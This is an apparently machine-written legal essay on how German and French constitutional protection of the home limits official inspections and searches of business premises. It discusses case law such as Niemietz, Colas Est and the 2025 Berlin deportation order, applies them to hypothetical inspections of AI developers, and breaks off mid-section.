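# German and French constitutional limits on searching corporate premises

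## Why constitutions written for homes apply to company offices

German and French law both limit when officials may enter a company's premises against its will, and in both countries the limits come from constitutional rules about the home. Suppose an AI developer refuses to admit officials who want to see its servers and its records of safety tests. A statute may allow the officials to enter anyway, they may need a judge's order, or they may have no power to enter at all. The answer depends mostly on what they intend to do inside and whom they work for.

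### The German text

Article 13 of Germany's constitution, the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), deals with the home. Its first paragraph reads in full, "The home is inviolable." The German word is *Wohnung*, which in everyday use means a flat, and the article does not mention offices, factories or firms.

Under paragraph 2, only a judge may authorise a search, a rule German lawyers call the *Richtervorbehalt* (judicial order requirement). The exception is "when time is of the essence", when another authority designated by statute may authorise the search. This applies if waiting for the judge would defeat the search, for instance because an employee is deleting files.

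Paragraphs 3 to 6 concern bugs and other technical surveillance. Paragraph 7 strictly limits all other interference. Officials may act "to avert a danger to the public or to the life of an individual". They may also act under a statute against an "acute danger to public safety and order", for which the text gives the examples of a housing shortage, an epidemic and young people at risk. The German wording, reprinted in *Wohnung zweiter Klasse* (Scholz and Werdermann, 2022), is slightly wider than this translation. It lets the statute serve the *Verhütung* (prevention) of urgent dangers, so the danger need not have arisen yet.

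Even so, hardly any routine inspection of a business fits paragraph 7. A food inspector who visits a bakery every spring is not responding to an urgent danger, and an official who checked an AI developer's logs once a year would not be either. If the paragraph applied to offices with full force, much of German business regulation could not use inspection visits. The Federal Constitutional Court avoided this in 1971 by holding that business premises count as a home but enjoy weaker protection.

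(A warning for anyone who looks up the older judgments: today's paragraph 7 was paragraph 3 until 1998. The Bundestag's *Geänderte Grundgesetzartikel* (2014), a table of constitutional amendments, dates the change to March of that year, when parliament inserted the surveillance paragraphs.)

A company can hold this right because Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends the basic rights to "domestic legal persons", meaning companies and other entities that can own property and sue in their own name, as far as the nature of each right allows. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, or BVerfG) applied this provision in January 2026. Its *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen die Durchsuchung bei einer Kapitalgesellschaft* (2026) confirmed that when officials search a company's business rooms, the right belongs to the company itself and, as a rule, not to its managers or owners.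 Article 19 also matters to anyone drafting an inspection law, because it requires a statute that restricts a basic right to name that right and its article.

### The French sources

The French constitution of 1958 has no article on the home. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, derived the protection from Article 66, which makes the judiciary responsible for protecting individual liberty. On 29 December 1983, the Council rejected a section of the Budget Act for 1984 on the investigation of income-tax and turnover-tax offences. It reasoned that the inviolability of the home is one aspect of individual liberty, so tax officials may investigate in "private places" only under a statute that gives judges a real part in the operation. *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, reproduces part of the decision.

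The other source is the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789, which has constitutional force in France and whose Article 2 lists liberty as a natural right. The difference matters in practice because only Article 66 assigns the protection of liberty to a particular set of judges.

### The courts

In Germany, people and companies who think that an authority or a court has infringed their basic rights can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, but they must first use up the ordinary remedies. In the 2026 case, investigators had searched a landscaping company on suspicion that it was not registering its workers for social insurance. The managing director had appealed against the search only in her own name. The company had therefore not used up its own remedies, and its complaint failed before the judges considered its substance.

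France splits the same work among several institutions. The Constitutional Council reviews statutes, either before they enter into force or when a court refers a question to it during a lawsuit. The ordinary courts, not the Council, decide whether a given raid was lawful. The highest of them, the Cour de cassation, hears civil and criminal cases on points of law and does not re-examine the facts. For years, a firm could appeal against a judge's authorisation of a tax search only to this court, until Ravon v France (2008) led to a reform. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, hears disputes about what regulators do under their own powers, including fines and inspections that no judge has authorised.

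The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights to both countries. It can find that a state has violated the Convention and award compensation, often a small sum, but it cannot annul a search or strike down a statute. In *Colas Est*, French inspectors had unlawfully seized documents from three road-building companies. The companies asked for the return of their fines, which totalled 14 million francs. The court awarded each of them 5,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage, plus costs.

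### How Strasbourg brought offices under the word "home"

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the German government argued that this did not cover professional life or premises. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It reasoned that most people form many of their relationships at work. Some people also work at home and others do private things at the office, so a sharp line would protect only those whose private and professional lives are mixed. The court noted that the French text of the Convention uses *domicile*, a broader word than "home", and that German courts already read their own constitution as covering business premises. It added that states would keep their power to interfere, and that this power "might well be more far-reaching" for business premises than for homes.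 Mr Niemietz was a lawyer with a small practice, and the court did not extend this protection to companies until *Colas Est*, ten years later, when it held that "in certain circumstances" a company too can claim respect for its registered office, branches and other premises. France argued that a company cannot claim this as forcefully as an individual can. The court did not really settle the point, holding that the raids in that case went too far "even supposing" that states have more latitude with companies.

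The extra latitude is therefore real, but these two judgments do not show how large it is. They do set a minimum level of protection. In *Colas Est*, the officials alone decided the number, length and scale of inspections, with no judge's warrant and no senior police officer present, and that was too little protection even for a company.

### Four kinds of visit

Officials need no power to enter if the firm freely lets them in, but the consent must come from the occupier. ECHRCaseLaw's *Home visit to inspect building work in the occupier's absence* summarises a Strasbourg judgment of May 2019 against France, about planning officials who had inspected a home while the occupier was away. The court found a violation because the officials had neither the occupier's consent nor a judge's authorisation, and because the occupier had no effective remedy afterwards.

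A regulatory inspection is a visit under a statute that lets officials enter business premises, look around and check records without a judge's approval. German law calls this an entry power (*Betretungsrecht*). According to Scholz and Werdermann, an authority is merely entering, not searching, if from the outset it wants only to check what is openly visible. In private flats, mostly chimney sweeps and fire inspectors use entry powers, which matter far more in the supervision of businesses. France has the same category. A competition ordinance of 1986 let inspectors enter premises that people used for their occupation and demand books and invoices without a judge's approval. In a judgment of 26 April 2000, available in extract on the legal database Lexploria, the Cour de cassation similarly held that environmental inspectors' visits to "classified establishments" (industrial and agricultural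 sites that may pollute or endanger their surroundings) were not searches under criminal procedure law. The lower court had reasoned that applying the rules on house searches would have deprived the inspection law of any effect.

In an administrative search, officials of a tax, competition or similar authority search for evidence and may seize it. In France this is called *visite et saisie* (visit and seizure), and a judge must authorise it. Under the tax procedure described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ravon et autres c. France* (2008), the judge must check concretely that the request is well founded, a police officer attends, and the judge may stop the operation at any moment. Competition officials have a comparable procedure. Mondaq's *European Court Of Human Rights Rules That Inspections By French Competition Authority* describes how a judge in Nanterre authorised a search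 of the drug company Janssen-Cilag in April 2009. Officials carried it out over two days in May, and the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the company's application in 2017. The German constitution has no separate procedure for administrative searches, but Article 13(2) applies to searches whoever conducts them. In *1 BvR 2138/05*, a case about a chamber of crafts (a public body that keeps the register of skilled trades), the BVerfG held that a visit needs a judge's order if it also serves to investigate a regulatory offence.

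The *Colas Est* raids show how hard it can be to distinguish an inspection from a search. On 19 November 1985, French competition inspectors entered fifty-six companies at once, without the management's permission, and took several thousand documents. The Paris Court of Appeal later held that no search had taken place because the inspectors had used a general right to inspect documents, and the Cour de cassation agreed that there had been no coercion. The companies made the good point that inspectors who hold both powers can switch from one to the other at any time, so even a polite request for files carries the threat of a search. The European Court of Human Rights declined to decide which label was right. It held that the officials had intruded on the companies' "homes" whatever French law called the operation, and that the lack of safeguards was enough for a violation.

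Police or prosecutors carry out a criminal search to investigate an offence, and the premises need not belong to a suspect. Mr Niemietz was not accused of anything when police and prosecutors searched his Freiburg office in November 1986. They wanted to identify the writer of an insulting letter to a judge, possibly sent under a false name, and a political group connected with the letter had for a time received its post at his office. In a little over an hour they went through four filing cabinets of client data and six files, and found nothing. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the search had a basis in German law but found it disproportionate, because the warrant covered any "documents" revealing the writer's identity, without further limit, and the search intruded on a lawyer's professional secrecy. The German constitutional judges likewise require the order to describe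 the suspected offence and the evidence, so that the people searched can check what the officers are doing. They apply this requirement flexibly. In the 2026 landscaping case, they accepted an order that did not limit the period the business records covered when they reviewed the search of the director's own rooms, partly because the company had existed only since 2019.

### Three kinds of visitor

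All of these examples involve German officials in Germany or French officials in France. These officials act under national statutes, and the constitutional rules on homes were written with national officials in mind.

A state may not exercise public power on another state's territory without that state's permission, so an American or British inspector in Munich has no more authority than any other visitor unless German law grants some. But EU law gives the European Commission inspection powers inside the member states. In its 1989 *Hoechst* judgment, which *Niemietz* quotes at length, the EU's Court of Justice refused to recognise a right to the inviolability of the home for businesses because national laws differed too much. It did require any intervention to have a legal basis and be neither arbitrary nor disproportionate. In support of its refusal, the court also noted that the European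 Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on the matter. That was no longer true after *Niemietz* three years later, yet in 1999 the EU's Court of First Instance still saw no reason to depart from *Hoechst*.

Treaty inspectors work for an international organisation and check on site whether a state and the firms within it comply with a treaty. For example, inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state has agreed to these visits in advance, but the constitutional right belongs to the firm, which has not agreed to them.

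This leaves several questions open for the AI developer that keeps its door closed to officials. How much less protection does an office get than a flat, and when does looking around it become a search? Can a German subsidiary of a foreign company rely on Article 13? In France, what must the judge check before signing, and what can the firm do once the officials have left with its files? Does any statute now in force let officials enter an AI company to examine its models, and could Germany or France lawfully give the same access to inspectors from another state, the EU or a treaty body?

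## Business premises as a weaker kind of home in German law

German courts still rely on the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 13 October 1971 (BVerfGE 32, 54) when officials want to enter a workshop or an office. The complaint concerned section 17(2) of the Crafts Code (*Handwerksordnung*), which lets a chamber of crafts send agents into a business to check whether it belongs on the register of skilled trades, and requires the owner to tolerate the visit.

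The constitutional judges let the complainant challenge the statute directly, without first going through the administrative courts. The Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2012), Bavaria's higher administrative court, gives their reason in a judgment on fire inspections. The statute itself imposed the duty to admit the inspectors, and the constitutional judges did not expect anyone to refuse an inspection and risk a fine just to find out whether that duty was lawful.

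### From the flat to the workshop

The Bundesverfassungsgericht started from the purpose of Article 13, which is to protect spatial privacy. The state, and anyone it authorises, must in principle stay out of the protected space if the occupier does not want them there. To make this protection effective, the court read "dwelling" broadly to include the rooms in which people work, make things and do business. It has repeated this reasoning several times, for example in *BVerfG 1 BvR 2138/05* (2007), an order in favour of a house painter.

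This generous reading created a problem for routine inspections, which rarely respond to the dangers that paragraph 7 (then paragraph 3) describes. If they all counted as "interferences and restrictions", most would be unconstitutional.

The court held that these inspections are not interferences in the sense of paragraph 7, so officials do not have to show a danger. According to Scholz and Werdermann, the court reasoned that business rooms need less protection because they are more open to the outside and serve contact with other people, whereas a flat belongs to a person's intimate sphere. The court limited this looser rule to rooms used purely for business. In living rooms the purpose of the right applies in full, and officials may enter and inspect only as paragraph 7 allows. It seems to follow that an engineer who works from a flat does not turn it into business premises, even by using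 a company laptop there.

### The four conditions

The relaxation is not unconditional. An inspection of business rooms escapes paragraph 7 only if it meets all of the following requirements:

- A specific statutory provision authorises officials to enter the rooms.
- The entry and the inspection serve a permitted purpose and are necessary to achieve it.
- The statute makes clear the purpose of the entry and the object and scope of the inspection.
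- Officials come only at times when the rooms are normally available for the business use in question.

This list does not include a duty to tell the occupier in advance, or even to explain the visit at the door. German administrative courts developed such a duty later. The Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof traces it to a judgment of the Federal Administrative Court of 5 November 1987. According to that judgment, the owner of a business is entitled to decide who enters rooms closed to the public, and to know who is in them and why.

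The Bavarian case shows the practical value of this right. A property company owned rental buildings at 27 addresses in Munich. The city's fire inspectors checked the stairwells and escape routes every six to eight years without telling the company, and got in by ringing a tenant's bell. The city argued that it needed to see everyday conditions, because owners who knew the date would clear the corridors for a day and then let them fill up again. It also argued that where a warning would undermine the check, informing an employee who happened to be present was enough.

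The court ruled partly in the company's favour, holding that the city must announce its inspections to the owner but need not agree a date and may give short notice. The judges were not much concerned that owners might clear their corridors beforehand, since this would still remove the hazard. They accepted that a statute may restrict the owner's right to know if the restriction is proportionate, but the Bavarian fire inspection law contained no such restriction.

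The Federal Administrative Court made the Bavarian judgment final in December 2013 by refusing to admit a further appeal, but it remarked that Article 13 probably did not apply to this situation and that the owner's property right was enough to support the result. The remark concerned parts of buildings that a landlord shares with tenants, so it need not count against a company that invokes Article 13 for its own offices. It does, however, make the judgment a less certain authority on that article.

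### The painter and the chamber of crafts

The 2007 order shows that the 1971 conditions can stop an inspection even when the statute is valid.

The painter worked in northern Bavaria. He was a trained journeyman without a master's certificate, so he did not qualify for the register. He had a permit for itinerant trade, which at first covered only repairs and small jobs on the spot. He said that he kept his tools in a garage that he also used privately. In October 2003 an agent of the chamber of crafts came to inspect the business and found nobody there. The agent announced another visit for a few days later, saying that the chamber suspected the painter of practising the trade illegally. The painter replied that the chamber had no right to enter and banned its agents from the property. The chamber then asked the competent authority to open proceedings for a regulatory offence, which can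 end in a fine.

Two Bavarian courts sided with the chamber. They held that it could inspect any business unless it was obvious that nobody practised a craft there, and the lower court added that an inspection could also serve to stop an illegal business. Most courts and commentators took the same view. (The lower court even relied on a provision that parliament had already repealed, and the appeal court did not correct it.)

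The Bundesverfassungsgericht disagreed. It found no fault with the statute, which named a purpose (checking the requirements for registration) and an object (the plots and business rooms of people who owe the chamber information). A cross-reference to the Trade Code set the scope of the inspection and the permitted hours. The court rejected the planned visit because it lacked a permitted purpose. The chamber already knew that the painter had no master's certificate and had not applied for an exemption, so nothing in his garage could affect the register. The court stated a general rule that the chamber has no power to enter under section 17(2) once even one requirement for registration is recognisably missing.

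The judges considered several other purposes the chamber might have had and rejected them all. The chamber's general task of promoting the interests of the crafts did not specifically authorise it to enter rooms, and protecting its members from a competitor was plainly not a permitted purpose. It also could not enter to collect evidence of illegal work, because since 2004 the Crafts Code has forbidden chambers to use what they learn in this way to prosecute offences. According to the explanatory notes to that amendment, such work was for the police, the prosecutors and the regulatory authorities, under the strict rules of criminal procedure.

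Article 13(2) led to the same result. The chamber itself said it had concrete grounds for suspicion, so the visit would have served at least partly to investigate an offence. A search is a deliberate attempt to find something the occupier would not reveal voluntarily. A visit with an investigative purpose comes close to that, so it requires a judge's order.

The order's instruction to read the 1971 conditions narrowly is probably its most important part for later cases. Inspections avoid the danger threshold only because they meet these conditions, and the court reasoned that reading them loosely would undermine the right itself. The national association of the crafts had tried to play the matter down by telling the judges that the chambers carried out fewer than 60 formal inspections a year across Germany, or slightly more than one per chamber. The judges took the case anyway because they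 saw signs that courts and chambers were neglecting the right in general.

An AI authority could make the same mistake as the chamber. Suppose a statute lets officials visit developers to check whether a model qualifies for a certificate. If the authority already knows that the developer has failed one of the requirements, officials cannot use that power to see what else the firm has been doing. They would need another statute that covers that purpose, or a judge's authorization.

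### Rooms that the owner has opened to the public

On 17 February 1998, in BVerfGE 97, 228, the Federal Constitutional Court dealt with places full of strangers, unlike the painter's garage, which was closed to them. The case concerned broadcasters' right to show short reports on events of general interest, such as major sports fixtures. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that this right did not violate the organisers' property rights, even where somebody else had bought the exclusive rights, but gave the legislature five years to amend the rules and settle the issue of fees.

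The court held that Article 13 protects business premises even where the owner has opened them to the public. The owner has partly given up the privacy of these rooms, but still decides the details of access and the purposes for which people may be there. A shoe shop that admits customers has therefore not agreed to admit people who want to examine its accounts. If that is right, an official who enters during opening hours to inspect the premises still needs statutory authority, even though any customer may walk in.

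In *Staatsrecht II*, a set of lecture slides from Saarland University, Gröpl (2022) marks the protection of publicly accessible business rooms as disputed.

Because opening a room to the public lowers its protection, the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof concluded that offices and storerooms that only the owner and staff may enter deserve more protection than a sales floor. These rooms are still business premises, but the owner has not given up any privacy there. German law thus appears to have at least three levels of protection, with flats at the top, closed business rooms in the middle and rooms open to the public at the bottom.

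### How can officials enter a protected room without interfering with the right?

The 1971 reasoning is easier to assess as a list of premises:

- **P1:** Article 13 protects privacy in space, and it can do so effectively only if it covers business rooms.
- **P2:** Apart from searches and surveillance, officials may interfere with this right only to meet the dangers named in paragraph 7.
- **P3:** Business rooms are more open to the outside than flats and therefore need less protection.
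- **P4:** Where a room needs less protection, an inspection that meets the four conditions is not an interference.
- **Conclusion:** Officials may carry out such inspections without showing a danger.

P1 is plausible, and the European Court of Human Rights later reached the same result in *Niemietz*. P2 comes more or less directly from the text. The problem is P4. If a room needs less protection, one would expect the state to need a weaker reason for entering it. It does not follow that entry leaves the right unaffected and so needs no reason at all. If officials enter after the owner has refused, they interfere with the right in the ordinary sense of the word. Gröpl counts entering and inspecting among the standard examples of interference, along with staying after the occupier has told the visitor to leave.

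The conditions themselves make P4 look odd. The rule about business hours does bear on how much a visit disturbs the firm. But the requirements that parliament has passed a clear statute and that the visit is necessary concern whether the state may intrude, not how disruptive the visit is. The agent's visit to the painter's garage would have been the same whatever the chamber knew about his certificate. Yet on the court's approach, that knowledge would determine whether the visit violated the right or left it untouched.

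One reply is that a business that invites customers, suppliers and applicants onto its premises has given up some of its privacy there, so it cannot complain as a family could when another stranger enters. The chamber of crafts made a similar argument in 2007. The argument works fairly well for a shop but less well for a locked storeroom, and the 1998 ruling weakens it even for the shop, since the owner invites only certain people for certain purposes.

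Proportionality seems to be a better defence of inspections. The national association of the crafts called an inspection a far milder measure than a search, and one that everybody in a regulated trade must expect. The chamber added that without inspections it would have to watch tradespeople, question their customers or set up sham deals, and that most firms would surely prefer a short visit. The painter won nonetheless, but these are sensible reasons for allowing inspections in general. The Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof likewise describes the constitutional court's 1971 rule as *allowing* impairments of the right if a clear statute authorises them and they are proportionate. This is consistent, since the right covers the room and the visit affects that right, but the state has a sufficient justification.

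The Federal Constitutional Court avoided calling inspections of business rooms interferences because Article 13(7) of the Basic Law limits when interferences are permissible, and a clear statute and a proportionate visit are not enough. If the court had called them interferences, it would have had to add an unwritten exception to the text or stretch the idea of an urgent danger. The crafts association took the second approach in litigation, arguing that breaches of the law were themselves an urgent danger because, without inspections, compliance would depend on chance and the goodwill of individual citizens. But officials could use the same argument to inspect any flat in Germany. By treating inspections of business rooms as something other than interferences, the court kept paragraph 7 strict for private homes.

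The reasoning is logically weak but has a decent practical justification, provided that it is confined to business rooms. In 2022, however, the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg applied it to the bedrooms of asylum seekers in reception centres. One of its divisions thought that staff could probably enter these rooms even without an urgent danger, because so many strangers live together there that the rooms are less private. The centre in question still lost, because it relied on its house rules and had no statute that set out the purpose, object and scope of the checks. Another division held that police officers who had followed a man into his room to deport him had not interfered with his home in the sense of paragraph 7.

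Scholz and Werdermann object that these judges first affirm the protection of the home and then hollow it out. Their complaint is about the extension. They accept the rule for offices and use its rationale to show why it does not fit a bedroom, which is not open to the outside and is the only place where the residents have any privacy. The Federal Administrative Court ruled on the deportation case on 15 June 2023, and that October the man took it to the Federal Constitutional Court, as the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2023) records. (The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte is a German organisation that brings test cases on civil rights.)

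The choice between the two accounts makes little difference to most firms, because both require a clear statute and a necessary visit. It could matter to those who draft the statute, because if an inspection is not an interference, the naming rule in Article 19 arguably does not require an inspection law to mention Article 13. Relying on this argument would be unwise. Bavaria's building code and its law on public order, under which the fire inspectors act, both state that they restrict the right to the home, and an AI inspection law could do the same in one line.

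### Is a laboratory or a data centre "open"?

The court's description of a room that serves contact with other people does not, in the ordinary sense, fit an AI developer's research floor or data centre. The research floor has no customers, and staff usually need a badge to get in. The data centre is even more closed, since most of the developer's own employees have no reason to go there.

A developer might therefore argue that the 1971 rule does not apply to it and that officials must show a danger under paragraph 7. This argument would probably fail. The court distinguished business rooms from living rooms, and it developed the rule for craft businesses, many of which have a workshop that no customer enters. The Bavarian judges thought the locked stairwells deserved more protection than a shop, but they still did not require the city to show a danger. The developer can claim the middle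 level of protection. The four conditions apply, and a court takes into account that the rooms are closed when it decides whether a particular visit is proportionate and whether the firm should have had notice.

AI inspections would differ from fire inspections most in the effect of advance notice. A landlord who uses the notice to clear the escape route makes the building safer, whereas a developer who uses it to delete the records of a failed safety test only makes the failure harder to find. The case for unannounced visits is therefore much stronger for AI, but the Bavarian judgment suggests that the legislature has to provide for them. On that court's reading, a statute that merely obliges the firm to "make premises accessible" would require an announcement, because a firm cannot open its premises to inspectors it does not know are coming.

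The rule on hours is hard to apply to a data centre, which runs day and night. The 1971 condition refers to the times when the rooms are normally available for their particular business use, not to office hours. Read literally, it would allow officials to enter a server hall at midnight. A court that reads the conditions narrowly, as the 2007 order requires, might limit entry to the hours when the firm's staff are there.

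The need for a clear object and scope is likely to cause more trouble. It is easy to describe what a chamber of crafts wants to look at, but a person who walks through a server hall learns very little about the models on the machines. A useful inspection law would therefore have to say whether officials may also read test records, query an unreleased model or copy its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). The more of this the law permits, the further the visit moves from the looking around that the court had in mind in 1971 and towards a search. Officials might also connect to the systems remotely without entering the building. Article 13 protects against more than physical entry, but the Federal Constitutional Court found in 2008 that it leaves gaps where the state gains access to computer systems, so other basic rights would have to fill them.

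The legislature could also satisfy paragraph 7 instead of avoiding it. The Baden-Württemberg judges held that whether a danger is "urgent" depends at least partly on how much harm is expected, and Scholz and Werdermann agree. The city of Munich went further, arguing that where important interests are at stake, a danger can be urgent without being imminent, and that even routine checks can serve to prevent it. If courts accepted this for AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon, officials might inspect the developer under paragraph 7 itself, and the openness of its rooms would no longer matter. It is hard to say whether courts would accept it. The argument requires evidence of a serious danger from the kind of system concerned, and a law covering every chatbot would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

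If a developer in Bavaria refuses to let officials in, the authority must issue an order before it can force entry, even when a valid statute permits the entry. The Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof requires the order to name the person who must tolerate the entry and to establish that the legal requirements are met. The authority can then enforce the order with penalty payments or direct force. The court justifies this requirement partly by the constitutional guarantee of effective legal protection, since the firm can challenge the order.

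## When a German inspection becomes a search that needs a judge

Officials with a valid entry power can force their way into a firm to inspect it once they have issued an order, but they need a judge's prior approval to force their way in to search it. An authority that wants to avoid asking a judge therefore has an incentive to call its visit an inspection, so how well Article 13(2) protects firms depends on how the courts define a search.

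### The bailiff cases

The definition that German courts still use comes from a Federal Constitutional Court decision of 3 April 1979 on bailiffs (BVerfGE 51, 97), who enforce court judgments, for instance by seizing a debtor's valuables. The code of civil procedure allowed bailiffs to search the debtor's home and did not mention a judge's order. The court held that Article 13(2) applies to bailiffs as it does to the police. The creditor already has a court judgment, but it establishes only that the debtor owes money, and no one has yet considered whether an official should search the debtor's home to collect it.

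On the court's definition, officials search when they look purposefully for people or things, or investigate facts, in order to track down something that the occupier does not want to disclose or hand over. This has three elements:

- Officials physically enter the rooms.
- Once there, they look for something in particular.
- The occupier would not reveal it unasked.

A chimney sweep enters a flat but is not looking for anything. A fire inspector looks for obstacles in the escape route, but anyone standing in the corridor can see them.

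The last element concerns the thing officials are looking for, so a firm cannot turn every inspection into a search by locking the front door. A blocked fire exit does not become a secret because the owner refuses entry. There can also be a search when the occupier has nothing to hide. For example, a bailiff who goes through an empty flat and finds nothing of value has still searched it.

On 16 June 1987 the court applied the same rule to business premises (BVerfGE 76, 83). A bailiff who wants to look for assets in a company's offices needs a judge's order, just as in a debtor's flat. Business rooms therefore have weaker protection than homes only when officials inspect them, not when they search them. The decision also dealt with a bailiff who holds an order for one creditor and wants to seize things for others on the same visit. The bailiff needs no further order as long as the extra work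 does not make the search longer or take it into more rooms.

### The battering ram in Berlin

For decades it was less clear how much officials had to do inside before a visit counted as a search. The Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) set a strict test in *Wohnungsbetretung zwecks Überstellung im Dublin III-Verfahren* (2023), a deportation case from a reception centre in Ellwangen, Baden-Württemberg, which the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) supported. Relying on its own case law going back to 1974, the court held that a search requires some activity in the rooms as well as entry. The police in Ellwangen had been able to take in the room at a glance, so on this view they had not searched it.

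The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint against that judgment, for formal reasons, but a similar case from Berlin reached it soon afterwards. According to the constitutional complaint that GFF (2025) filed, police used a battering ram on 10 September 2019 to break into the home of a refugee from Guinea, a room in a temporary shelter, in order to deport him. They had no judge's order and relied on section 58(5) of the Residence Act, a 2019 provision under which officers merely "enter" a home if facts suggest that the person they want to deport is inside.

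The Berlin courts disagreed about whether this was a search or entry. The administrative court at first instance considered it a search, according to a statement by the police union GdP (2025) to the constitutional judges. The Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg called it entry in February 2024, and the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow a further appeal.

On 30 September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the higher administrative court's decision and sent the case back (2 BvR 460/25). GFF's *Police operations at the initial reception centre Ellwangen and in Berlin* summarises the reasoning. Whether the police are searching depends on their purpose when they enter. They are searching if they intend to find and take away a person and do not already know for certain that the person is in the room and where. This applies even if they see the person at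 once and don't have to look behind a screen.

The court rejected the Federal Administrative Court's approach for two reasons. First, a judge is supposed to review the plan before officers enter, which is impossible if the need for a judge depends on what they find inside. Second, the older test produced arbitrary results, since a tenant in a single small room would have had less protection than one in a flat with many corners. Both reasons seem logically sound to me, especially the first.

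The order leaves the police very little room to use section 58(5). PRO ASYL and GFF's *Grundrechtliche Vorgaben bei Abschiebungen aus Zimmern in Geflüchtetenunterkünften* (2026), a practice note for shelter staff, names only two situations in which they could still rely on it: they see through a window where the person is, or they enter with the person or directly behind them.

Some courts have been slow to adjust. In *2 E 2330/26* (August 2026), the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen authorised a search for a man due for deportation. It explained that officers may enter a home without an order, but that a search could become necessary if the man hid when they arrived. The constitutional judges had rejected similar reasoning eleven months earlier. The court's reasoning did no harm here, because the authority had asked for a judge's order anyway.

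### What follows for visits to firms

Not every inspection is a search under the 2025 order, because an official who wants only to see what is open to view is not trying to find anything hidden. The 1971 conditions still apply to such visits to business rooms. Similarly, the practice note accepts that officials may still check fire safety even in bedrooms to prevent serious dangers, although it recommends giving the residents several days' notice.

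Part of the court's reasoning also does not carry over to offices. The court stressed that people in a shared shelter have nowhere else to withdraw to, which makes their rooms especially worthy of protection. But this argument concerned whether an assigned room is a home and how much protection it deserves. The definition of a search is a separate matter, and the same definition has applied to offices since 1987.

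It therefore seems fairly safe for firms to assume that officials must decide before the visit what they intend to do, and cannot wait to see whether the documents are lying on a desk. It also seems fairly safe to assume that parliament cannot turn a search into an inspection by using the word "enter" in a statute, as it more or less tried to do in section 58(5).

The purpose test could also make every inspection a search, a difficulty that the Berlin case did not raise. A food inspector who visits a bakery is, in a sense, hoping to discover facts that the baker would rather keep quiet. One answer is that the inspector's purpose is to check the state of the kitchen, whatever it turns out to be, and that mouse droppings on the floor are in plain view. That answer works for routine visits, but less well when the inspector arrives after a tip-off with a particular breach in mind. The case of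 the painter and the chamber of crafts suggests that officials need a judge once a visit serves to investigate a suspected offence, even if it also has a regulatory purpose. It is still an open question when a tip-off amounts to that kind of suspicion.

### From a tour to a copied server

The definition becomes clearer when one applies it to things that inspectors actually do.

Walking through a firm's premises with an employee is not a search, as long as the inspectors only look at what is openly visible. Noticing something suspicious should not turn the walk into a search after the fact, because they did not come to find it. They would need a new legal basis before looking for more.

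Reading a meter is very unlike a search, because everybody knows where the meter is and it is there to be read. In a related case in 2006, a customer had lost a lawsuit and had to let the gas supplier into the flat to remove the meter. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil and criminal court, decided that the bailiff could enforce that judgment without a separate search order, since nobody would be looking for anything. For the same reason, an inspector would not need a search order to read a data centre's electricity meter, perhaps to estimate how much computing the centre does.

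Asking for a file is harder to classify. If the firm hands it over, the officials have not tracked anything down. This is true even where a statute requires the firm to produce its records under threat of a fine, although the firm may feel it had little choice. If the firm refuses, the officials can impose the fine or go to a judge. They cannot look for the file themselves without a judge's order, because they would then be searching for something the firm has declined to hand over.

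Opening a locked cabinet to find out what is in it will nearly always be a search. The exception would be a cabinet that is itself the object of the inspection, such as a fuse box that an electrical inspector has to examine. Bavaria's law on administrative enforcement, as worded, permits officials to enter the home of a person who has not complied with an order and to open locked doors and containers, without mentioning a judge. The Bavarian courts read the provision as also covering searches, but they require a judge's order for them because the constitution does.

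Copying a server is nearly always a search, and the search continues after the officials leave, because German criminal procedure treats going through seized devices or copies for relevant material as part of it. When investigators read the data weeks or months later, they must still have a suspicion, and reading it must still be proportionate. They may also follow a connection from a device on the premises to storage elsewhere if they would otherwise risk losing the data, which matters for any firm that keeps little on its own machines. An inspector who takes a whole disk to look for one log is searching, whereas an employee who exports that specified log for the inspectors is doing something closer to handing over a file.

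### One statute with both powers

The German competition act (*Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*) contains an inspection power in section 59a and a search power in section 59b. Under section 59a, the competition authority may examine a firm's business documents during its usual business hours. The firm has to produce the documents and let the officials in. The authority orders the examination itself, without a judge, and states its subject and purpose in the order.

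Section 59b allows the authority to search business premises and homes if it can presume that they contain documents it is entitled to see. Except in urgent cases, it needs an order from the local court at its seat, which for the federal authority is in Bonn. During the search, it may seal rooms and documents and ask employees to explain what it finds.

Under section 59a the firm fetches a contract and the officials read it, whereas under section 59b the officials look for the same contract themselves, including in places the firm did not mention. Who finds the document seems a better dividing line than how sensitive it is or how many officials are present. This also gives the authority a sensible order of steps, since it can ask for documents first and go to a judge if it has grounds to think the firm is holding some back.

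But asking first warns the firm, so an authority that suspects a cartel will normally go directly to the judge and arrive unannounced. That leaves section 59a for cases where nobody has much reason to destroy evidence. An AI authority with these two powers would probably use them the same way.

### What the judge has to examine and write down

According to the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, a judge who receives an application must examine the matter independently and be satisfied that the search is proportionate. In the case before that court, the authority had applied to search three homes where the man might be staying. The court allowed the search of his room in a reception facility but refused the other two, where his partner lived with a baby born the month before and a four-year-old. It found that the authority could wait until the maternity protection period ended.

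In a criminal case, the judge needs concrete facts that point to an offence, not just conjecture. The threshold is low because a search usually takes place early in an investigation and is supposed to produce the evidence. The written order must describe the suspected offence and the evidence.

Two recent decisions show how much precision this requires, and both are fairly lenient.

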